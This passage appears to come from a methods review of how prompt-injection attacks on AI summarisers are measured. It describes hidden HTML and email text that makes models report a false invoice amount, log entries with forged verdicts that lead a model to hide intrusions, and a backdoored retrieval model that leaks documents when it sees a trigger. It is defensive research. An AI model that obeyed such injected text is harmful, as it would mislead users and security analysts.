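To separate the attack's effect from these other causes, Verma and Yadav needed at least a baseline comparing two clean summaries of each page. This would have taken only 140 more summaries per model. If ROUGE-L has a standard deviation of 0.15 across pages, the average baseline would have a standard error of about 0.013, which is small enough to show whether a ROUGE-L of 0.301 is far below normal.

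### Studies that compare clean outputs with each other

In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of baseline without any attacks. They had three small models write 100 summaries of each document, always with the same prompt and default settings, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. The results for one news article follow.

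| Model | Mean cosine between clean summaries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | 0.159 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.744 | 0.112 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.823 | 0.075 |

Verma and Yadav's averages of about 0.70 are within this range, so similarities that low can occur without injection. The comparison is rough because the models and documents differ, and cosine similarity also depends on the embedding model.

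Baselines can also differ this much between models, so the nearly identical scores of Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B IT don't show that the attacks affected both models equally.

A baseline from other documents is also risky. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that the amount of variation differed significantly between documents in all three of their datasets, which cover news, medicine and law. The baseline should come from the same pages, model and settings as the attacked summaries.

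The measured baseline variation also depends on the score used. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) compares five summaries per model and book with a reference. BERTScore was very consistent across the five, but ROUGE-1 varied so much that some error bars were about 50%. A seemingly large drop in ROUGE may therefore be normal variation for the model being tested.

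Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn the baseline into a formal test. They collect k outputs from the original prompt and k from the changed prompt, then measure the similarity between every two original outputs and between each original output and each changed one. With k = 5, this gives 10 original pairs and 25 mixed pairs.

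The test measures how far apart the two sets of similarities are. It then repeatedly shuffles the labels "original" and "changed" among the ten outputs, recalculating the distance each time. If few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the change probably affected the outputs. The test has to shuffle the labels among outputs rather than similarities because each output contributes to several pairs, so the similarities aren't independent.

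Testing for a difference between summaries of the attacked and clean pages would show whether the injection changed the summaries, but not whether the model followed the hidden instruction. Harmless extra text could also produce a significant result. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) deals with this problem by counting irrelevant changes to a query as "no difference".

The equivalent control for Verma and Yadav would be a third version of each page, with harmless text of similar length in the same HTML attribute. Suppose ROUGE-L is 0.40 between two clean summaries of a page, 0.35 between a clean summary and one from the harmless version, and 0.30 between a clean summary and an attacked one. Then 0.05 of the drop comes from the extra text and another 0.05 from its being an instruction. Without the controls, a reader could attribute the whole 0.70 gap between 0.30 and a perfect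 score of 1 to the attack.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) uses a similar control for detectors of hidden text in PDFs. It pairs injected files with harmless files made from the same base document, because a detector could otherwise learn to recognise side effects of the generation process. One detector that used only the extracted text scored perfectly on held-out files but failed checks for such shortcuts. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) describes about 86,000 clean–clean pairs of prompts that serve as a baseline for a similar number of injected–clean pairs. Both studies include the comparison that the web-page study lacks, although they test detection and do not measure damage to summaries.

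An LLM judge that rates similarity also needs to be checked. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), LLM judges compared documents with themselves. Under three of the four judging prompts, identical documents scored 100 more than 99% of the time. The other prompt had the model extract facts from each document first, and identical documents averaged only 58 because the model often extracted different facts each time.

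### When the attack changes the voice

Verma and Yadav give an example in which the injection succeeds and the attacked summary is written in the voice of a pirate. The style changes sharply, but much of the clean summary's content survives, so a reader could still learn a good deal about the page.

Similarity is a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded in such cases, as an invented version of the harbour-bridge summary shows. The clean summary is "the council approved harbour bridge repairs on tuesday". A pirate version might read "ahoy the council be approvin harbour bridge repairs on tuesday". Seven words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 14/18 = 0.78. On another run, the model might ignore the injection and write "on tuesday councillors backed repairs to the harbour bridge". Only three words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 6/17 = 0.35, less than half the score of the successful attack.

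Embedding similarity would probably rate the plain rewording higher than ROUGE-L does, but it may not be good at detecting a change of voice. Rauba and colleagues tested something close to the pirate instruction by adding "Act as a comedian", "Act as a child" and other roles to a healthcare question. Measured with embeddings, GPT-4's answers shifted significantly under the comedian role. In Gemma-2-9B, which is probably the model Verma and Yadav tested or a closely related one, three of the four medical roles produced a significant shift, but none of the four non-medical roles did. Rauba and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern, and they attribute such results to greater variability in small models.

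When the role experiment was repeated with ROUGE-L as the similarity measure, only the child role produced a significant shift. The comedian and doctor roles both had an effect size of 0.26. In a separate test of prompt length, no role had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens. A web page with its raw HTML can easily be longer than that, so even a comparison with a proper baseline may miss a change of voice.

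Whether a summary written in pirate style counts as damage depends on what the user needs. It counts towards the attack success rate (ASR) because the model obeyed the attacker, but it keeps much of its usefulness despite its low similarity to the clean summary. An attack that kept the style and altered one fact would produce a summary that is very similar to the clean one but misleads the reader.

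### The hand labels

Because the similarity scores are weak evidence of whether an attack succeeded, the study's main finding depends on the manual labels. These show that text in invisible HTML can change a model's summary, and did so more often with Llama 4 Scout than with Gemma 9B IT.

The evidence is limited. Verma and Yadav made the pages themselves, and small synthetic pages may be easier or harder to attack than real ones, which contain far more text. The paper also gives inconsistent page counts, though both ASRs fit 140 pairs exactly. A small error in the count wouldn't change the limits on the failed attacks, which depend only on the published averages and rates. Two models are too few to explain why one was more vulnerable.

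The labels need a clean baseline as much as the scores do. Verma and Yadav describe successes as noticeable changes in the summaries, but clean summaries can also differ noticeably. Bhatnagar and colleagues scored each summary's agreement with its source from 0 to 1, and Gemma 3's 100 summaries of one article averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.29. A second clean summary may therefore omit or distort something the first got right. A model is unlikely to talk like a pirate by chance, but an annotator could mistake a missing detail or a change of emphasis for the effect of an injection.

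Annotators could test for this by labelling pairs of clean summaries mixed in with the attacked ones, without knowing which is which. If they marked 5% of the clean pairs and 5% of the failed attacks as successful attacks, the corrected ASRs would be (0.293 − 0.05)/0.95 = 26% for Llama and (0.157 − 0.05)/0.95 = 11% for Gemma.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) examines hidden prompts in scientific papers. Some papers contained white text that told AI reviewers to give a positive review and not to highlight any negatives. GPT-4o did not follow the instruction to leave out negatives. It wrote positive reviews, but it also rated the same papers very highly in the clean control, without the hidden text, so the positive reviews alone do not show that the injection worked.

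## Altered facts in email and security-log summaries

An attack can cause harm by changing a few words in a summary, such as an invoice amount or the verdict on a suspicious login, while the summary still reads normally. Two studies from 2026 tested such attacks on summaries of an email and of security logs. Both checked the output for specific facts instead of using ROUGE or BERTScore. Checking facts suits these attacks better because the two scores hardly change when only a few words do, and can even rise when a summary omits something important.

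### A false invoice amount in ten runs out of ten

Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test that Forcepoint published on 25 August 2026. Forcepoint sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the post gives enough detail to assess the test.

Gibney, a researcher in the company's X-Labs group, built an Outlook add-in that sent an email's headers and body to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a short instruction to summarise. He prepared two versions of one email that looked almost identical on screen. One version also contained 472 characters of invisible text, so the model received 1,009 characters while the recipient saw 537. The invisible text presented a false date and amount as the correct ones and told the model not to mention the change.

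He chose four outcomes before the runs, then had the model summarise each version ten times at temperature 0.

| Outcome | Clean runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| States the false amount, EUR 46,200 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Gives the false date and time, 3 September at 14:00 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Names a person from the real email | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| States the real deadline, 21 August | 10/10 | 0/10 |

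None of the attacked summaries mentioned the hidden notice or any contradiction. The ASR is therefore 100% for this email, but ten runs at temperature 0 are nearly copies of one run, so they are weak evidence about other emails. The summariser also had no protection against injection, which Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build one. His post doesn't support the paraphrase by ReversingLabs, another security company, that the test proves the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions.

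*Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a follow-up in which Gibney put the false details in a forged second message within the email thread. The forged message appeared in plain view, after 30 blank lines or as hidden text, each with and without an explicit instruction to the model. According to the Japanese trade report *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), all 60 summaries contained the false amount of EUR 46,200, while the genuine message said EUR 8,650. In the three versions with an instruction, the summaries also omitted all four true facts that Gibney checked for. Counting only the false amount would miss this difference, because the result is 100% in every condition.

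The version with a visible forged message and no instruction is a borderline case. Anyone who opens that email sees the forged message too, so a summary that gives both amounts may accurately describe a misleading email. In that case, finding "46,200" in the output doesn't show that the model carried out an injected task.

It is unclear how often attackers try this outside laboratories. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026) describes an example from the security company Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the GenAI Security Project at OWASP, a software security organisation, told ReversingLabs that he had not seen evidence of routine, large-scale use.

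### Two wrong numbers in a 20-word summary

A constructed example, loosely based on the Forcepoint email, shows how ROUGE treats a change of this kind. The clean output has 20 words:

- Clean: "the supplier review is on 24 august and the open invoice for 8650 euros is due before the next order"
- Altered: "the supplier review is on 31 august and the open invoice for 46200 euros is due before the next order"
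- Reworded: "an invoice for 8650 euros is outstanding and payable before ordering again the supplier review takes place on 24 august"

The altered summary keeps 18 of the 20 words in the same order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 2 × 18/(20 + 20) = 0.90. Each wrong number changes the two word pairs that contain it, so 15 of the 19 pairs still match and ROUGE-2 is 30/38 = 0.79.

The reworded summary is true and also has 20 words. It shares 13 words and eight word pairs with the clean output, and the longest shared sequence is the seven words "invoice for 8650 euros is before the".

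| Compared with the clean output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered (two false numbers) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Reworded (true) | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Someone using these scores to detect attacks would investigate the harmless summary. The actual Forcepoint summaries would probably have scored lower than the altered one here, because the injection also made the model omit much of the email. But most of that drop would come from the missing text, and an attacker could avoid it by asking the model to change only the figures.

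### Security logs: 0% by one measure and 96% by another

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a model that helps security analysts read logs. Attackers write parts of these logs themselves. For example, a web server records the address and browser name sent with each request, so an intruder can put text for the model in the same request as the intrusion attempt.

The researchers generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added an injection to each malicious entry. GPT-4o-mini then summarised the entries at temperature 0. In the attack they call context manipulation, the injected text imitates the structure of trusted output, with a forged end to the log and then a forged verdict. In persona hijack, it is written as if it came from someone with authority, such as an administrator.

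Pandey and Bhujang calculate two measures on the malicious entries. The suppression rate is the share of these entries that the model explicitly labels benign. The injection success rate for summaries is the share of outputs that accept the injected instruction, omit the attack or give a benign verdict that the log contradicts. Their discussion of the results also includes summaries that soften the description of the attack or conclude that no action is needed.

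| Defence | Persona hijack: suppression | Persona hijack: injection success | Context manipulation: suppression | Context manipulation: injection success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a basic prompt | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Tags around fields and a warning | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Tags, warning and keyword filter | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Tags, warning and fixed output templates | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

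By the researchers' count, context manipulation succeeded on about 115 of the 120 malicious entries with the basic prompt, without producing any explicit benign labels. A monitoring system that searched only for such labels would have missed all of these successes. For persona hijack, whether the keyword filter appears to help depends on the measure. Compared with the basic prompt, the filter nearly triples the suppression rate but lowers injection success from 49% to 35%.

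The paper doesn't state whether people, fixed rules or an LLM judge scored the summaries, and scorers could easily disagree about a category like "softened". The suppression rate for context manipulation is 0% with every defence, but this can't mean that no summary called a malicious entry benign. The paper's example of a successful context manipulation is a summary saying that the entry "has been classified as benign". Perhaps the measure counts only a formal label and not a sentence that reports one.

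The study also didn't test malicious entries without an injection, which would have shown how often the model overlooks attacks anyway. Its results for another injection type, text made to look like encoded data, partly fill this gap. That type had a 0% injection success rate on summaries with the basic prompt, so the model rarely omits attacks on its own, and ordinary omissions can't explain the 96%.

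The paper's claim that summarisation is the most vulnerable of its three tasks is less well supported. Averaged over the four attack types with the basic prompt, injection succeeds in 38% of summaries and 21% of classifications. But an attack on classification counts as successful only if the label is "benign", whereas an attack on a summary also counts if the summary omits or softens information. If only suppression counted, summaries would look far safer than classifications, at 2% against 21%.

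### How a mean score hides omissions and substitutions

Neither study has reference summaries, but an example shows how altered facts would affect a typical ROUGE-1 score. A 60-word summary that shares 24 words with a 60-word reference has an F1 of 48/120 = 0.40. Two wrong numbers lower the score to 44/120 = 0.37 if the reference contains the correct ones, and don't change it if the reference doesn't mention them. If the attack altered one summary in ten this way, the dataset's mean would fall by at most 0.003.

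Omission can raise the score. If a summary loses k words, of which j matched the reference, then

$$F_1^{\text{new}}=\frac{2(m-j)}{|o|-k+|r|}$$

which is higher than before whenever j/k is less than half of the old F1. At 0.40, the threshold is one match in five deleted words. Deleting a ten-word sentence about an intrusion that has one match with the reference raises F1 to 46/110 = 0.42. With four matches, F1 falls to 40/110 = 0.36, and if this happened to one summary in ten, the mean would drop by about 0.004.

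Omissions are easier to detect in very short summaries. When a model summarises a single log entry and leaves out the attack, it has little else to report, so overlap with an accurate summary would probably fall a lot. In a summary of a whole day's logs, the same attack might take up only one sentence, so leaving it out would probably reduce the overlap less.

BERTScore is weak at detecting substituted words because opposites such as "approved" and "rejected" tend to have similar embeddings. BERT learned its embeddings by predicting hidden words from their surroundings, and both words fit in "the council ___ the repairs". Amounts pose the same problem, since almost any figure can follow "an invoice for".

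If the 18 unchanged words in the constructed example had a similarity of 1.00 and the two numbers had a similarity of 0.80, BERTScore F1 would be (18 + 1.60)/20 = 0.98. Weighting rare words more heavily would lower the score only slightly. Even if the two numbers carried 30% of the total weight, the score would be 1 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.94.

### Checking facts instead of wording

An entailment classifier estimates whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One way to apply it to summaries is SummaC, which Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe in their review of such methods. It compares each summary sentence s with every document sentence d, keeps the highest entailment score E for each summary sentence, and averages these:

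$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max_{d\in D}E(d,s)$$

Under prompt injection, a summary's SummaC score can depend heavily on whether the document it is checked against includes the hidden text. If the summary says that the invoice is for EUR 46,200, the genuine sentence might give that claim an entailment score of 0.02 and the hidden sentence 0.97. SummaC keeps the higher score, so the false claim looks well supported if the hidden text is included. Researchers should therefore check attacked summaries against the clean document. A deployed system has no clean copy, but it can use the text that the recipient sees. That would catch the false amount in Forcepoint's first test, but not the one in the forged message, which is visible to the recipient.

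Averaging can also hide an error. If four sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.02, the average is 0.76, which might look like an ordinary score. Reporting the lowest sentence score or the number of unsupported sentences makes the error easier to see.

Entailment doesn't detect omissions, because a summary that leaves out the intrusion can still be true in every sentence. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that recall-based measures don't capture faithfulness and that faithfulness measures don't capture coverage. Question answering can test both, with a separate score for each. In *LongSumEval* (2026), coverage is the share of questions about the document that the summary can answer. For consistency, the method generates questions and answers from the summary and compares each answer with the document's answer:

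$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n_a}{|Q_d|},\qquad \text{consistency}=\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_i \mathbb I(s_i>\tau)\,s_i$$

Here n_a is the number of answerable questions, Q_d and Q_s are the questions from the document and the summary, s_i is the similarity of two answers, and τ is the threshold below which an answer scores zero.

Suppose there are four questions about the clean Forcepoint email, on the amount, review date, person and deadline. The attacked summary answers the first two, so coverage is 0.50 even though both answers are false. Consistency should catch these errors, but only with a strict comparison of answers. *LongSumEval* allows exact or partial matching, ROUGE-1 F1 or embedding similarity. ROUGE-1 gives "46200 euros" and "8650 euros" a similarity of 0.50, which would pass a low threshold. The weaknesses of word overlap and embeddings can therefore affect a measure meant to avoid them.

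Comparing lists directly is a simpler way to check amounts, dates and names. A program extracts them from the clean document and the summary, then looks for items that occur in only one. In the constructed example, neither of the altered summary's two numbers occurs in the clean text, so precision on numbers is 0/2, compared with a ROUGE-1 of 0.90. The program has to recognise that "€8,650" and "8650 euros" are the same amount, and it can't detect a correct amount attached to the wrong invoice. It would also miss the wrong verb in the false harbour-bridge summary. Items missing from the summary need some judgement because summaries leave things out by design. Gibney dealt with this by choosing the essential facts in advance.

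### How reliable the fact checks are

Gharsallah and colleagues took correct answers to 100 questions and produced five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many errors. A good measure's score should fall steadily as errors increase, so its correlation with the error level should be close to −1. RAGAS, which splits texts into individual claims and checks each one, reached −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini. Correlations for six LLM judges, which graded whole answers, ranged from −0.62 to −0.74.

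Splitting the text into claims seems to matter more than the choice of model. With Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was −0.74 when the model judged the answers and −0.83 when it only split them into claims, which an entailment classifier then checked. However, the test used answers to questions rather than summaries. A correlation across five levels of error also doesn't show how often a measure catches a single wrong date, the level closest to the Forcepoint attack.

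*LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares 14 automatic measures of summary quality with human ratings on seven datasets. A version of SummaC agreed best with the human ratings of factual consistency, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.65 on news and 0.70 on scientific papers. Without ties, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that SummaC and the raters ordered about 83% of pairs the same way. Measures of this type did not work as well in specialised domains, which is a reason for caution with security logs. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) also found that measures not based on LLMs did much worse in one of its domains.

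LLMs can check individual facts well. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed strongly with human labels when it matched and verified facts on 120 summaries. *TracSum* (2025) compares three automatic entailment checkers with a human annotator on ten medical abstracts. The checkers' F1 scores for claims ranged from 71.4 to 73.0, and the human's was 74.3. These averages are encouragingly close, but disagreements about individual claims could cancel out in them, and a payment email may have only one claim that matters.

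*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses four measures that verify claims against external knowledge sources. These can help with public facts, but no encyclopaedia or search engine can confirm the amount on a private invoice. Checking that amount requires the original email or the company's payment records.

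## BERTScore on ordinary queries, corrupted summaries and texts written to score well

Researchers often report BERTScore beside ROUGE because it can credit synonyms and rewording. Three studies help to judge how useful the extra score is. One uses BERTScore to show that a tampered model still answers ordinary queries well, another tests whether BERTScore can distinguish an intact summary from a damaged copy, and the third scores strings that no reader would accept as summaries. None of them tests summaries under prompt injection, but BERTScore is a weak check on quality in all three.

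### A change of 0.01 on ordinary queries

In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study data theft from systems that retrieve private documents and pass them to a language model to answer a question. In their scenario, the model's supplier has tampered with it during training so that it leaks the retrieved documents when a query contains a secret trigger. They include prompt injection only as one of the attacks for comparison, but they use the same kind of measurements as prompt-injection studies, with BERTScore for utility and ROUGE-L for attack success.

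A tampered model has to answer normal queries about as well as an untampered one, or its users might become suspicious. The table gives BERTScores comparing the models' answers with reference answers, for queries without the trigger. A third dataset, of computer code, has a different utility score.

| Model | Medical questions: untampered | Medical questions: tampered | Email questions: untampered | Email questions: tampered |
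|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the tampering has a limited effect on utility. Whether a change of 0.01 is negligible depends on how far the score could have fallen, and for BERTScore that can be a very short distance. According to the BERTScore package's note on rescaling, scores from the large RoBERTa model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95.

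Part of the reason is that the vectors of different tokens tend to point in similar directions. Suppose each vector has a component of size 3 in a direction that all tokens share and a component of size 1 that depends on the token's meaning. Even if two tokens have opposite meanings, as in (3, 1) and (3, −1), their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. The matching step raises the score further, because only the best match for each token counts. In a text of 60 words, nearly every token will have a fairly similar match, even if it is only a comma or another "the".

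The baseline, which is the average score of unrelated sentences, turns a small change into something more meaningful. If ordinary answers score q, unrelated text scores b, and the mean has fallen by Δ, the fall is as large as if a share

$$f=\frac{\Delta}{q-b}$$

of the answers had turned into unrelated text. With the baseline of about 0.83 implied by the sample output of *bert-score 0.3.13*, a fall from 0.91 to 0.90 on the email questions gives f = 0.01/0.08, or about one answer in eight. Ministral-3-8B's fall from 0.92 to 0.87 gives 0.05/0.09, or more than half. The same falls could also come from small changes of wording in every answer, so these figures don't establish that the tampering did any damage. They do mean that a small difference in BERTScore can't establish the opposite.

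However, 0.83 may be the wrong baseline. It applies to the large RoBERTa model without rescaling, and the medical scores of 0.63 to 0.76 are all below it, which would make the answers worse than unrelated sentences. A different embedding model is a more likely explanation, but *RAGLeak*'s description of its utility metrics doesn't specify the model or whether the scores are rescaled. If they are rescaled, unrelated text scores about zero, and the fall from 0.91 to 0.90 corresponds to 0.01/0.91, or about one answer in ninety.

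Default settings don't resolve this, because they differ between programs. Hugging Face's version of BERTScore leaves rescaling off unless the user enables it. The configuration in the `gec_metrics.metrics.bertscore` module of gec-metrics, a grammar correction toolkit, turns rescaling on and uses a smaller BERT model.

The spread of scores between individual texts also helps in judging the size of a change. *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, a study of hospital summaries written by a language model, reports a mean BERTScore of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a fall of 0.01 in that study would be one standard deviation. The mean ROUGE-1 score was 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

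Chance is a smaller problem in *RAGLeak*, which sets aside 2,000 queries per dataset for evaluation. Even if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.001. Rounding matters more, because the reported fall from 0.74 to 0.73 could be anything from almost nothing (0.7351 to 0.7349) to almost 0.02 (0.7449 to 0.7251).

A researcher can measure the right baseline without running the model again, by scoring each answer against the reference for a different query. A fall from 0.74 to 0.73 is 7% of the gap between the original score and the baseline if these mismatched pairs average 0.60, and 25% if they average 0.70.

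### What a cut-off does to ROUGE-L

To measure theft, Chen and colleagues compute ROUGE-L between the extracted text and the retrieved documents, and count an attack as successful if the score is above 0.5. This gives an attack success rate (ASR), unlike the overlap averages in most studies of summaries, but the cut-off discards most of the information in the score. The results below are for *RAGLeak*'s own attack, except in the last row. The two reduced versions each omit one component of the attack.

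| Condition | Mean ROUGE-L | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Emails, Ministral-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B, reduced version A | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B, reduced version B | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B, no attack | 0.46 | 0.44 |

On emails, two models with almost the same mean differ by 22 percentage points in ASR. On code, the version with the higher mean has the lower ASR. The same is true of the two reduced versions for Llama-3.2-3B on emails, so the two measures disagree on the order in two of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

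Such reversals are possible because the ASR depends only on how many scores exceed 0.5, not on how far they exceed it. Three outputs that each score 0.55 have a mean of 0.55 and an ASR of 100%, while three that score 1.00, 1.00 and 0.45 have a mean of 0.82 and an ASR of 67%. A person whose document leaked word for word would probably consider the second set worse.

The last row shows that 44% of ordinary code answers pass the test for theft when nobody is attacking. The share is 40% to 44% across the three main models. *RAGLeak* explains that the system retrieves code relevant to the query, and that code written for similar purposes shares syntax and function calls. The paper correctly notes that resemblance alone can't explain why the full attack raises the ASR on Qwen2.5-3B from 0.44 to 0.87, but 87% still overstates how often the attack succeeds. If failed attacks pass the test as often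 as ordinary answers do, the real success rate is (0.87 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44) = 77%.

The same background rate makes another attack look less effective than no attack. When a tampered Qwen2.5-3B paraphrases the retrieved code, only 11% of outputs pass the 0.5 threshold, compared with 44% of ordinary answers. The lower rate means that the tampered outputs look less like code from the private collection, not that the tampering prevented thefts, since the ordinary answers involved none. A paraphrase could still score below 0.5 while revealing everything important about a document.

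Even a complete copy of a document can go uncounted as a successful attack. The system retrieves three documents per query. If ROUGE-L is an F1 score against all three joined together, and they are equally long, an output that copies one of them word for word scores 2 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.50. That doesn't exceed the cut-off, so the theft would not be included in the ASR.

One defence in the study flags any output whose ROUGE-L with the retrieved documents exceeds 0.5. It reduces the ASR of all the attacks that copy or paraphrase openly to zero, because the success test applies the same rule to the same text, so every successful theft triggers the detector by definition. The detector would also flag about four in ten ordinary code answers. The *RAGLeak* attack escapes because the attacker processes the output further before the success test scores it, while the detector examines the raw output.

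Other studies use different cut-offs. *ER-MIA* (2026), which tests false entries in a chatbot's long-term memory, counts an attack as successful if ROUGE-1 falls at all for that question, and separately if it falls from above zero to zero. The first criterion is very generous, because if the model rewords its answers from run to run, many scores will drop without an attack, perhaps close to half of them. The second is strict, because a completely wrong answer doesn't count if it shares even the word "the" with the reference. A study of attacked summaries that uses a cut-off should therefore also apply it to clean outputs and publish the distribution of scores.

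### Summaries with one word in ten damaged

Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, directly tested whether metrics give damaged summaries lower scores. The summaries came from models that are now old, such as T5, BART and Pegasus, but the metrics have changed little since then.

The documents are annual reports of companies on the London Stock Exchange, with an average length of 52,000 tokens. The reference summaries are sections taken from the reports themselves, such as the letter to shareholders. A small T5 model produced summaries of 500 reports, and the researchers made three damaged copies of each summary, with about one corruption for every ten words:

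- Word dropping deletes words.
- Word permutation swaps two neighbouring words.
- Mask filling replaces words with ones that a BERT model predicts from the context.

They then scored the intact summary and the damaged copy against the references. A metric's accuracy is the share of summaries for which the intact version scores higher, with ties counted as failures. Random scores without ties would give an accuracy of 50%.

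| Metric | Words dropped | Words permuted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 82.6% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| ROUGE-2 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| ROUGE-3 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| ROUGE-S1 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| ROUGE-S2 | 94.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 92.2% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 88.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| BERTScore | 60.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| BARTScore | 63.6% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
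| BLEURT | 55.6% | 63.2% | 57.4% |

ROUGE-3 counts three-word sequences, while ROUGE-S and ROUGE-SU count pairs of words that may have other words between them. BARTScore and BLEURT, like BERTScore, rely on pretrained language models.

ROUGE-1 scores zero on permuted words because swapping words leaves the word counts unchanged, so the original and permuted summaries always tie. It doesn't penalize this kind of damage, but it doesn't reward it either. Its misses on dropped words probably have a different cause, because deleting words that don't match the reference raises F1.

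BERTScore is right 61% to 67% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, since the standard error with 500 summaries is about two percentage points, but detecting the damage in only 22% to 34% of the summaries and guessing on the rest would give the same accuracy. Every ROUGE variant except ROUGE-1 did far better than BERTScore on permutation, where Zmandar and colleagues had expected BERTScore to do better. BERTScore detected replaced words more often than any other kind of damage, although the researchers had expected them to be especially hard for it because a BERT model had chosen them to fit the context.

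The way the summaries were produced may explain this. T5 predicted the beginning of a summary, and the system then continued by copying from the matching place in the report. An output could therefore be nearly identical to a reference section or come from a different part of the report. Any damage to a near-perfect copy lowers BERTScore. If the output is about something else, a damaged word may match the reference slightly better or slightly worse than the original word did, so which version scores higher would be close to chance. The published averages are not enough to confirm this.

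ROUGE's high accuracy on this test is less useful for prompt injection than it looks. The test always compares a summary with a damaged copy of itself, so nearly all the wording stays the same and any lost match is easy to detect. It has no control that rewords the summary without changing its meaning. ROUGE would usually give that version a lower score too, because it measures whether the words have changed, not whether the change matters. In the test by Zhang and colleagues that did include true paraphrases, BERTScore beat ROUGE-L.

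The damage was also much heavier than in a typical attack on facts. Corrupting every tenth word would put about 100 corruptions in a 1,000-word summary. Even with damage this heavy, BERTScore rated the damaged version at least as high as the undamaged one in more than a third of cases. It is even less likely to detect a single altered invoice amount in a 1,000-word summary.

ROUGE's settings could also hide some small changes. Zmandar and colleagues removed common English words before computing ROUGE, as researchers sometimes do so that "the" and "of" don't inflate the score. Lists of such words often include "not", in which case "the auditor did not approve the accounts" and "the auditor did approve the accounts" would have identical ROUGE scores.

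The paper concludes that ROUGE is better suited to extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the document, and that BERTScore and BARTScore suit abstractive ones, which use new wording. The corruption test supports the conclusion about ROUGE but can't support the one about BERTScore and BARTScore, because the references and most of the system's output were copied text.

### Strings that score like good summaries

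Random damage tests whether a metric gives lower scores to summaries corrupted by accident. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (Mu and Lim, 2022) tests text written deliberately to score well. Mu and Lim built a system that takes a news article and returns a high-scoring string that obviously isn't a summary. They compared two versions of it with six published summarisers on CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset with 11,490 test articles. METEOR is another word-matching score, which also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. All values in the table are multiplied by 100.

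| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| Bottom-Up (2018) | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 34.2 | 87.71 |
| PNBERT (2019) | 42.69 | 19.60 | 38.85 | 41.2 | 87.73 |
| T5 (2019) | 43.52 | 21.55 | 40.69 | 38.6 | 88.66 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
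| Non-summaries, version 1 | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| Non-summaries, version 2 | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

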